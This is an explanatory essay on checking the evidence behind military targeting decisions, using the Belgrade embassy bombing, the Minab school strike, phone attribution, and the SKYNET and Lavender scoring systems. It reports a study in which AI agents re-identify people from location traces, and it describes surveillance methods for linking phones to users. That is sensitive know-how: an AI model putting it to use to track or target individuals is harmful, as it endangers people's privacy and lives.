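From then on the guess "took on the mantle of fact", in Pickering's words. Reviewers asked about the target's military value, the choice of weapon and the risk to civilians nearby, but none asked how anyone knew this was the right building.

They did check several databases, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and all of the databases still placed it at its old site across the city. The list of targets and the list of places not to hit were not compiled independently, so both contained the same outdated entry. The US European Command's review compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that mapping analysts had put into the database, which Pickering called a circular process. In terms of Goldman's ratio, the coordinates would have matched whether or not the building was the directorate, so the match was no evidence that it was.

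Independent evidence of the embassy's location was easy to find. The address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the right location. American officials had also visited the new building, but nobody consulted them about the target. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the directorate and tried to raise it with working-level colleagues, but after missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up, the officer was still checking when the building was bombed.

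In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre (1999), told Congress that the larger failure was that the target folder did not describe how the analyst had located the building. Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the method had they known of it. One remedy he suggested was to describe the method in every folder, with a higher standard for city office buildings than for unmistakable sites such as oil refineries.

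Hamre also defended the system. He said that NATO forces had attacked more than 900 targets and that, as far as he knew, this was the only one that staff had placed in the wrong building, a success rate of 99.9 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because investigators had not yet found the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage. A wrongly chosen warehouse might also never have come to light, whereas a government whose embassy is bombed reports it within hours.

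In the *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing* of 10 May, the Pentagon first blamed an outdated map, but Pickering later said the map was only part of the cause. The Chinese government rejected his account too, and that October The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken alleged that the strike was deliberate, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. If the strike was deliberate, the street numbers explain very little. The details of the official account come from the US government, which carried out the strike, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

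### Sourcing rules for written intelligence

Since then, US intelligence agencies have adopted detailed sourcing rules for their written assessments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets them out in two directives. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers reasoning, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citation. The table compares their main requirements with what the approver of the invented building's nomination has on the screen.

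| What the directives ask of a written assessment | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Numbered citations to the most original suitable source, with an identifier for retrieving it | Three icons |
| A note when the information is much older or newer than the document | No date |
| A clear division between intelligence, assumptions and judgments | "A known commander's phone", which mixes a call with a guess about its user |
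| The causes of any important uncertainty | 87 per cent, unexplained |
| Plausible alternative explanations | None |
| Significant contrary information and disagreement between analysts | None |

Directive 203 defines "probable" as 55 to 80 per cent and "highly probable" as 80 to 95 per cent. The invented summary calls the building a "probable command post" but gives a figure of 87 per cent, so either somebody used the wrong word or the word and the number refer to different claims. A reviewer could spot this mismatch without access to the evidence.

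The comparison is a little unfair to target records, since the full folder can contain much of this material. Directive 206 itself applies only to types of product that agencies have designated, and it encourages but does not require a summary of which sources corroborate or conflict. In a crisis or an urgent military operation, an agency may send out the product first and add the missing sources up to 30 days later, which is little help to someone who must decide on a strike the same day. Still, the directive's glossary lists a database as a possible analytic product, so an agency could apparently designate its target records and hold them to this standard.

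ODNI has also extended the rules to newer kinds of data. Federal News Network reported that a standard signed in December 2024 sets out how analysts should cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI.

Tracing has to work forwards too, from a discredited source to everything that used it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) requires an agency that withdraws a report to notify everyone who received it and explain why. Other agencies must be able to quickly find any of their own products that repeat or rely on the report, and warn their readers. If the listening post withdrew the March call, that search would find an assessment with proper citations, but it would find the building's record only if somebody had kept the link to the call through matching, merging and summary.

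### Tracing the invented building

A reviewer who has the folder can do the tracing in four steps.

1. **List the sources.** For each claim, write down who or what first recorded it, when, and under which report number. A report that quotes another report is not the end of the trail. If secrecy rules block the way, mark the item as untraced and do not count it as a separate source.
2. **Find common ancestors.** Take the items in pairs and ask whether a single mistake could have produced both. The usual suspects are a shared handset, tip, map, database entry or detection model.
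3. **Separate observation from inference.** "This handset connected to the mast near the mill at 14:10" is an observation. "The commander was in the house" also assumes that he had the phone and that the phone was in the house, when the mast may serve the whole neighbourhood.
4. **Name the one item whose removal would sink the case.** Take away each ancestor in turn, along with everything that descends from it, and see what still supports the nomination.

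Using the earlier numbers, three icons that each multiply the odds by 10 give the building a probability of 91 per cent. If the reviewer finds that the intercept and the phone records both come from one handset, only two sources remain and the probability falls to about 50 per cent. If the image analyst then admits to having read the transcript before labelling the video, and the reviewer judges that the label only doubles the odds, the probability falls to about 17 per cent. Without the handset, the only evidence is a video of a house with some cars outside, which would look much the same if a family lived there. The case depends on the handset, and in particular on the claim that the commander was using it.

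Graf notes that engineers usually find out what a sensor contributes by switching it off and seeing what gets worse. For a nomination, this test requires removing a source along with everything derived from it. If someone switched off only the phone records, the intercept and the image label it influenced would remain. The score might barely change, and the nomination would look well supported because the remaining copies of the same information would still support it.

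The critical item may be an assumption rather than a document. In Belgrade it was the assumption that parallel streets had matching numbers, and without it nothing connected the embassy building to the arms agency. A list of maps and reports would not have included it. Under Directive 203, analysts should state such linchpin assumptions explicitly and explain what follows if they are wrong. A reviewer can ask whoever developed the target to do the same.

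A nomination that rests on one item can still be sound. A sharp, recent picture of a missile launcher may be enough to establish what the object is, while ten reports based on the same overheard call may not be. A reviewer who knows which item is critical can use the remaining time to check it. For the house by the mill, the reviewer would phone the linguist to ask what the man on the call actually said, then ask whoever matched the handset to the commander why they chose him over his brother.

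## Checking how old the record is: the Minab school strike

A reviewer can trace a claim to its source, find that the source was right when it was written, and still approve a strike on the wrong people because the claim stopped being true years ago. That seems to be what happened in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The building had once been part of the base, and American target records still listed it as military.

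The Pentagon investigated but has not published its findings. Much of the public account therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame another office.

### The strike and its death toll

According to a reconstruction by AP (2026), teachers phoned parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Some parents were at the school when the missiles hit. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school building and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so the mistake was probably in the choice of target rather than a missile going astray.

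President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. By March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. Video of the attack on the base shows Tomahawk missiles, which no other country in the war uses.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, wrote that state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, but AP gives 168 as state media's total for everyone killed. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

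The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks harm in conflicts. It spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. AP reports that Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. A United Nations mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Because the figures match exactly, the mission may have used Airwars' list, in which case its count doesn't independently confirm theirs.

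### What the satellite pictures showed

In pictures from 2013, the building and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarised a CNN investigation. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post dated the dividing wall to 2015 and found a play area on Google Earth from 2017. An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, appears to show people playing in the yard, according to Yuan's report on the same CNN investigation for China's state news agency, Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026).

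Three American organisations could have noticed that the record was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the "target coding" that labelled the building as military. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) created the coordinates from the DIA's data and were responsible for checking that data. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with pictures or data from the third organisation, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining all three. It also reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

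Nobody has publicly established how old the pictures used for the strike were. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing The New York Times, says they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the play area were all there by then. If the reported age is right, the pictures were dangerously old but still recent enough to show the mistake, and the military label must have been older still. However, someone may have confused the age of the pictures with that of an analyst's note, which also dates from 2019. CNN's sources described intelligence about ten years old, which would fit the label better.

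A reviewer looking at one picture might still have missed the school. A sports field beside a barracks is not strange, since sailors play sports too. Comparing an old picture with a new one makes the signs much clearer, because a military base has little reason to wall off one of its own buildings and open gates from it to the street. Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, makes a similar point in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

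### The analyst's note of 2019

The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the authoritative database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A US official confirmed to AP that an analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike, but that word did not spread far enough among military and intelligence staffs, and the people developing targets did not know about it.

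The database was MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its replacement, MARS (the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), is supposed to automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. The DIA oversees both MIDB and MARS. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson cited the thorough analysis done by the assigned analysts.

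It is also unclear who was responsible for correcting the entry. Each target in the database has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for the Minab building. The 2019 analyst may not have had permission to edit the entry, since American rules restrict who can change target records. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst also submitted a change request.

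Unlike the officer who doubted the Belgrade target, the Minab analyst had years to act before the strike and may reasonably have thought that recording the change was enough. The note is a clear example of the disclosure gap because target developers had no routine reason to open the system that held it.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. According to Yuan, both MIDB and MARS clearly indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed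 directly to the strike on the school.

Some senior people therefore knew that the records were unreliable, though it doesn't follow that any of them knew about the school. It is also unclear whether the warning was attached to this building's record or covered Iranian targets in general. A warning on every record is easy to ignore because it doesn't separate the bad entries from the good ones. But it still removes the reason for trusting any entry, so it is an undercutting defeater for the whole list.

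Yuan reports that Pentagon leaders were pressing subordinates for targets, and that analysts first updated the mobile ones that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order made some sense, because a launcher's recorded position may be useless by the next day, while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and small yearly changes add up. Suppose 1 per cent of the military buildings on a list pass to civilian use each year. The share still military after t years is 0.99 raised to the power t, which is 99 per cent after one year and about 90 per cent after ten. Any one ten-year-old label would probably still be right, but striking 1,000 such buildings would mean hitting about 96 civilian ones. The true rate may be much lower, but the list should be checked to find out rather than assumed to be current.

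Delay would also have had drawbacks, because a first-day attack catches ships and crews before they disperse, and Trump wanted to stop Iran's navy from interfering with commerce in the region. That is a good reason to attack boats and launchers early, but a much weaker reason to attack a two-storey building, behind its own wall, based on a record that staff were supposed to update first. The command could have struck the rest of the base and left that building until someone had looked at a recent picture.

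### Vetting, the final review and public traces

It is unclear whether anyone used the optional vetting process. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before first-day strikes would be unthinkable for a commander. But three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting. Both accounts could be right if analysts vetted the building while it still belonged to the base. The target folder could then accurately describe the building as vetted, but without a date, the person approving the strike could not tell from that description whether the vetting was still current.

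Vetting is optional, so someone has to suspect a problem with a target before requesting it. A building listed as part of a naval base would not obviously have raised suspicion, and the people deciding whether to request vetting may have been relying on the label that vetting would have corrected.

Albergotti reports that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they noticed an anomaly, common practice was to send the target for closer review with computer vision, which can compare satellite pictures for small changes. It is not known whether anyone requested that review. The weakness of this arrangement is that the tool best able to find an overlooked change is used only after a person has noticed something odd.

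Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

The school was not hard to find in public sources. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, and its play area was visible on Google Earth. Some targeting experts have since suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Public listings can be wrong, and an enemy could invent a school to protect a depot, so a listing alone should not settle what a building is, but it should be enough to make someone check again.

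The Pentagon's no-strike list, which is meant to record schools, hospitals and other protected places, was another possible safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating such lists, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Staff cuts then stopped the updating. An outdated no-strike list had also failed to protect the embassy in Belgrade.

### What the approver probably saw

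The Pentagon has not released the target folder or any image of the screen, and it has not named the person who approved the target. The right-hand column below is therefore inferred from the reporting and from how such systems usually present targets.

| Information about the building | What the approver's screen probably showed (inference) |
|---|---|
| Its identity | A military label, coordinates and a priority |
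| The age of that label | No date, or the date of some later edit to the record |
| The wall, entrances and play area | A clear picture of the compound, with no older picture beside it |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Nothing |
| The staleness warnings | A warning if the software carried it over from the database, and otherwise nothing |
| Vetting | Possibly a status, but not what the vetting had compared |
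| Public listings of the school | Nothing |

The building's label on the target list is uncertain. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot target in the same area. According to The Decoder, the building's old classification was as a naval facility. None of these labels would have given an approver an obvious reason to think children might be there.

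In judging the approver, what matters most is whether the warnings appeared on the screen. If one did, the approver went ahead despite a known defect. If they stayed in the database, the approver may not have known that the label was old, and whoever put the target forward or designed the display bears more of the responsibility. CNN's account of senior commanders bypassing warnings does not show whether the approver saw one, because those commanders may not have approved this target.

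### The dispute over AI's role

In March, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information. Officials cited by The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and described the strike as a common, if sometimes devastating, human error.

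In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for software, citing people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the findings. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended striking it on the opening day of the war. Some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They used it to complete target-list work in minutes that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Another summary, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), adds that some had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. That headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has published no such conclusion and Bloomberg's sources also blamed old intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

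Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven for re-checking the intelligence behind a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and the inquiry's findings were still unpublished.

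These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The false label probably predated Maven, so the mistake could have originated with people and old data even if Maven passed it on. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, which is consistent with what Petraeus said. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the software made people less likely to check. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know than people who spoke within three weeks of the strike, but they were anonymous. Staff who skipped a check have a reason to blame the software, and Palantir has an equally obvious reason to deny that it was at fault.

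Albergotti's claim that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones already on a list, now looks weaker. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended this fixed site, and The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked targets during the planning for Iran. An AI program that compared satellite pictures or searched the web might well have caught the error by finding the school. But it could not have read the 2019 note unless somebody had connected it to the tool that held the note.

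Bloomberg reported that some users thought Maven would find bad data, while the company that built it says this was not its responsibility. The users' expectation is more useful to a reviewer than the argument over blame. If neither the software nor the staff compared the label with newer evidence, the absence of a flag was no evidence that the label was right, because a barracks and a school would both have appeared without one. A reviewer should ask what a tool checks before being reassured by the absence of a flag.

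CNN reported that MIDB and MARS did carry warnings. The warnings may never have reached the Maven display, or some officers may have seen them and gone ahead while others waited for Maven to find the problem. Only the military's own records can show which happened.

### The unreleased inquiry and the UN findings

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon's inquiry would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM led it and submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers. CENTCOM then kept the report. A US official told Cohen the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Other sources said CENTCOM had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although it might have helped commanders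 who were still ordering strikes. They also said the Pentagon had not ordered the usual detailed review of the strike's damage.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams also covered the plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

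The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission concluded that American forces had deliberately aimed at the building. They could still have believed it was military, and the mission accused them of recklessness because they did so little to find out.

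*Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the investigators used satellite pictures, video and dozens of interviews. Iran refused them unhindered access and answered only about a quarter of their requests. Washington did not reply to three letters, Shalev reports, and a State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible. Without American records, the mission could establish what a careful reviewer would have seen from above, but it had much less evidence of what the people in the targeting chain had seen. If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed warnings, those warnings are stronger evidence of recklessness than the pictures. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the more limited claim that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

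### How to date a nomination

For each claim, the reviewer needs to know when a sensor or person last observed the fact, when someone drew the conclusion from it, and when someone last compared that conclusion with a newer observation. A single "last updated" field is not enough, because it can change when a clerk corrects a spelling. In the Minab case, the nomination was from 2026, but the observation used to classify the building as military apparently dated from before the wall went up. An analyst had compared that classification with a newer observation in 2019, but the result never reached the record.

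A nomination is as old as the oldest observation it needs. Suppose a picture from last week shows an antenna on the house by the mill, but the claim that an armed group uses the house comes from a six-year-old property record. The picture proves that the house still stands and has an antenna, but it doesn't update the claim about the occupants, so the reviewer should treat the nomination as six years old until someone checks who lives there.

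A staleness warning should stop a nomination until someone has made a new observation and compared it with the old one. Clicking to acknowledge the warning should not clear it. For a fixed building, it may be enough to compare a recent picture with the one behind the original label, though a picture cannot always reveal a change of use indoors. If people would die because of the delay, a commander may still have to decide on old evidence, but the record should then name that commander and give the reason. When hundreds of targets carry warnings, analysts can start with those close to homes and public streets and hold back the ones they don't reach. This will delay some sound targets, but it will also show the command how much of its list nobody has checked.

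The reviewer then has to look for notes that contradict the record, including in systems that do not feed the authoritative database. Searching by coordinates is safer than searching by target name or number, because an analyst who found a school may not have filed it under the name of a naval base. The search should cover the no-strike list, older imagery reports, and public maps and listings in the local language. Someone with access has to search any systems the reviewer cannot open. The reported result should list every place searched, because a search of MIDB alone would have missed the 2019 note.

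## Checking that a phone or a pattern of behaviour belongs to the right person

The building in Minab stayed in place while its use changed. People move, and phones pass from one person to another, so a nomination against a person can go wrong in more ways. The approver's screen may show a name, a dot on a map and the words "target is at this location", but the equipment recorded only a radio signal. It takes five inferences to get from that signal to a man whom the force may lawfully attack, and the screen usually shows only the last one.

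### From a signal to a lawful target

The first inference is that the selector belongs to this handset. A phone has several selectors: the number and the SIM code move with the SIM card, while another code stays with the handset. Anyone who puts the commander's old SIM into a different phone takes over his number, and anyone who buys his old phone takes over its handset code. If the record lists all of these under one name, a reviewer can't see the swap. Phones also broadcast temporary identifiers that change regularly to prevent tracking. *CrossLink* (2026) shows that an eavesdropper who listens to several radio protocols at once can link old identifiers to new ones, because they don't all change at the same moment. This makes a device easier to follow, but each link adds another inference and doesn't show who is carrying the phone.

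The nomination also depends on the handset being where it is shown on the map. A satellite fix is much more precise than a mast record, but an error of ten metres can still place a phone on the wrong side of a shared wall, and the fix may be an hour old.

Even if a phone belongs to the target, someone else may be carrying it. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), a study for transport planners, describes location data as "agnostic about who was holding" the device. Families share phones, and a man who suspects that someone is tracking him has good reason to leave his phone with a brother or sell it.

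Even if analysts are right about who is holding the phone, he may not be the man in the file. He may share the target's name or nickname, or live in the same house. In 2023 an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer. US forces had believed he was a senior al-Qaeda figure. More than a month later, according to Airwars, an American official admitted that they were no longer confident of this. Central Command's investigation later concluded that it had misidentified its target.

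Even when the force knows exactly who someone is, it still has to make a last, legal inference about whether it may attack him. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that belonging to a suspect network is not enough, because whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends largely on what he does. Phone records mostly show whom he calls and where he goes. Under the First Additional Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to reject that presumption, but under a July 2023 revision commanders are to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

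### Multiplying the links

Suppose each of the five inferences has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more or less likely. The chance that all five are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

A case made entirely of 95 per cent claims is wrong nearly one time in four. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole chain, an approver would need to be about 99 per cent sure of every link. If the mistakes are related, the chance that the whole case is right could be anywhere from 75 per cent, if no two mistakes ever occur in the same case, to 95 per cent, if they always occur together. Related mistakes are common. For instance, if the commander sold his phone, the file will have both the wrong carrier and the wrong identity.

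Real links are rarely equally reliable, and the weakest one matters most. Four links at 99 per cent and one at 60 give a 58 per cent chance that all five hold. In the example of the house by the mill, suppose the 87 per cent on the screen is only the chance that the phone is the commander's. If the other four links are at 95 per cent each, the chance that all five hold is about 71 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask which link the number applies to and who estimated the others, since often nobody did.

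### Recent attempts to name a phone's user

Software has become better at making some of these links. In *Smartphone User Fingerprinting on Wireless Traffic*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025) told people apart by patterns in their encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, which differ because people favour different apps and use them differently. Their system identified the user with 98.4 per cent accuracy, but it had only 12 people to choose from, and it recognises habits it has already profiled without attaching a name to them. The method might be more useful to a targeting reviewer for detecting a change of user. If the way a phone is used changes abruptly, it may have a new user, which is a good reason to stop trusting the old attribution.

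In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) had AI agents identify people from location traces using only the open web. The agents worked out where a phone was at night and during the working day, found the addresses, and searched directories, registers and social media for someone who matched both. They named 19 of 43 Swiss volunteers, 18 of them correctly. On average, each trace took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

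The agents did well partly because they could abandon a search. They could stop at a large apartment block, for example, since many people sleep at the same address. The system also looked for independent corroboration of its top candidate, and in two cases it found the right name but did not have enough evidence to confirm it. Later stages could add to the addresses found earlier but not revise them, which prevented the system from changing the location evidence to fit a promising name but also from correcting a wrong address. In two other cases, the agents found the right household but couldn't tell which member owned the phone. In a targeting file, this would be the problem of telling a commander from his brother.

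Thees and colleagues simulated the traces around each volunteer's real home and workplace, so the study included no phones that had been sold, lent or left with someone else. The 95 per cent accuracy among the named cases therefore measures how reliably a regular routine was matched to a name in a country with good public registers. It does not show whether the owner is carrying the phone today.

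### Finding people by behaviour

Sometimes the analysts start without a name. They have a few phones whose users they think they know, and they search for other phones that behave the same way. The best public record of this method is a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in *SKYNET* (2015). SKYNET was a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from phone metadata, meaning records of calls and locations without the content of the calls.

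The NSA's analysts started with seven known courier phones, each represented by a selector, which is a phone number paired with a SIM code. They described every phone by 80 features of its travel and use. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate the couriers from 100,000 selectors drawn at random. To test it, they held back one courier at a time, trained on the rest, and checked whether the classifier found the missing one. When they set the threshold so that it missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other selectors. The full search covered about 55 million selectors. One person may use several selectors, though press accounts often report the figure as 55 million people.

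A companion presentation, also headed *SKYNET*, lists behaviour that the wider program looked for, including only receiving calls, frequently switching the phone off, and "excessive SIM or handset swapping". Swapping is hard to score because it may look suspicious but also makes it less certain whose phone it is. A system that counts swapping only as suspicious will raise a person's score even though the evidence of who that person is has become weaker.

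The slides name one success, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and also notes his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied membership to The Intercept (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, and letters found in bin Laden's compound describe him as a journalist whom al-Qaeda was comfortable dealing with. The NSA declined to explain the label.

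In one sense the classifier worked, because a reporter who meets al-Qaeda's leaders will travel and use the phone much like the couriers who carry their messages. But it could not tell the two apart. Anyone checking the result against government records would have found apparent support for it, because Zaidan already had a number on a terrorist watch list. The slides give no evidence for that entry. It may have been based on the same contacts and journeys, in which case it would not independently confirm the classifier's result.

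### What 0.18 per cent means in a population of 55 million

A false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent sounds tiny, but its effect depends on the base rate, which is how common couriers are among the phones searched. Nobody outside the agencies knows the number. Assume that 2,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers:

- True hits: 50 per cent of 2,000 = 1,000.
- False alarms: 0.18 per cent of about 55 million ≈ 99,000.
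- Share of flagged selectors that belong to couriers: 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1 per cent.

The flag is still strong evidence. A courier is about 278 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (50 ÷ 0.18), and a flag raises the chance that a phone belongs to a courier from about 1 in 27,500 to 1 in 100. But because couriers are so rare, about 99 of every 100 flagged phones belong to someone else. A second test of equal strength would raise the chance to about 74 per cent, but only if it were independent, which another analysis of the same phone's records would not be.

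Most of the flags would be wrong even if the invented figure of 2,000 couriers were far off. With 20,000 couriers, about 9 per cent of the flags would be right, and with 200 it would be 0.1 per cent. The analysts also reported a better classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent. That would cut the false alarms to about 4,400, but with 2,000 couriers fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The analysts got this improvement by adding phones to their set of examples. They found these phones by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Some of the new examples may therefore have been people whom an earlier analyst had merely suspected, chosen because they already fitted the travel pattern the model was built to detect.

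### The dispute over SKYNET

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the testing when the slides drew wider attention in 2016. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports his objections that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that the results would be worthless if the same records were used for both. The slides show that the analysts held back each courier from training before testing on him, which partly answers the second objection. It is unclear from the slides whether the analysts also kept the ordinary phones used for training separate from those used for testing.

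The small sample is harder to correct for. A miss rate of about half means that three or four of the seven phones were missed, and the true rate could easily be 20 or 80 per cent. The NSA had also already found these seven couriers, and better-hidden ones may behave differently. The analysts' assumption that none of the 100,000 random selectors belonged to a courier made little difference, because with 2,000 couriers in the country, the sample would contain only about four, compared with 180 false alarms.

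The NSA also checked the 500 top-scoring selectors against those already under surveillance. It found 21 matches, when chance would have produced fewer than one, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap shows that the classifier found the sort of people who interested the agency, but Zaidan was that sort of person too. The Intercept noticed members of Pakistan's spy agency on the visible part of the list.

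Defenders reply that no published evidence shows that a SKYNET score alone ever led to a strike. Just Security's article on doubt considers it much more likely that metadata was one of several sources that human analysts used. The death toll supports that view, since the roughly 4,000 people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004 would have been a small fraction of the list if the government had treated every flag as a target. A method that improves the odds from 1 in 27,500 to 1 in 100 is very good for choosing whom to look at next, but it would be a terrible way to choose whom to kill.

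Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". A score can influence a decision without settling it. An analyst who sees "highest scoring selector" beside a name may read the next ambiguous intercept less charitably. The approver needs to know whether the score started the inquiry or somebody later counted it as evidence. If it started the inquiry, it has already been used to select this person from millions, and the case for a strike has to rest on other evidence.

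Signature strikes don't rely on a name, so a namesake can't cause a mistake, but the case for a strike then rests entirely on the legal inference. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article, asserts that such strikes make up most American drone strikes and that software almost certainly recommended one that killed a Yemeni man's relatives. The second claim is a plausible inference by the writer, but the article's only evidence for it is that US forces lacked good human sources in Yemen and relied heavily on signals intelligence.

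### Lavender's error rate

Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the risk-scoring system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. Abraham's article *‘Lavender’* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reports that the known mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

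Lavender's 10 per cent error rate and SKYNET's 0.18 per cent measure different things. Lavender's is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and the comparable figure for SKYNET is 99 per cent, assuming 2,000 couriers. Even so, 10 per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. It is also unclear what the officers compared the sample with. If they used the army's own intelligence files, the check would have missed any mistake that those files shared with Lavender.

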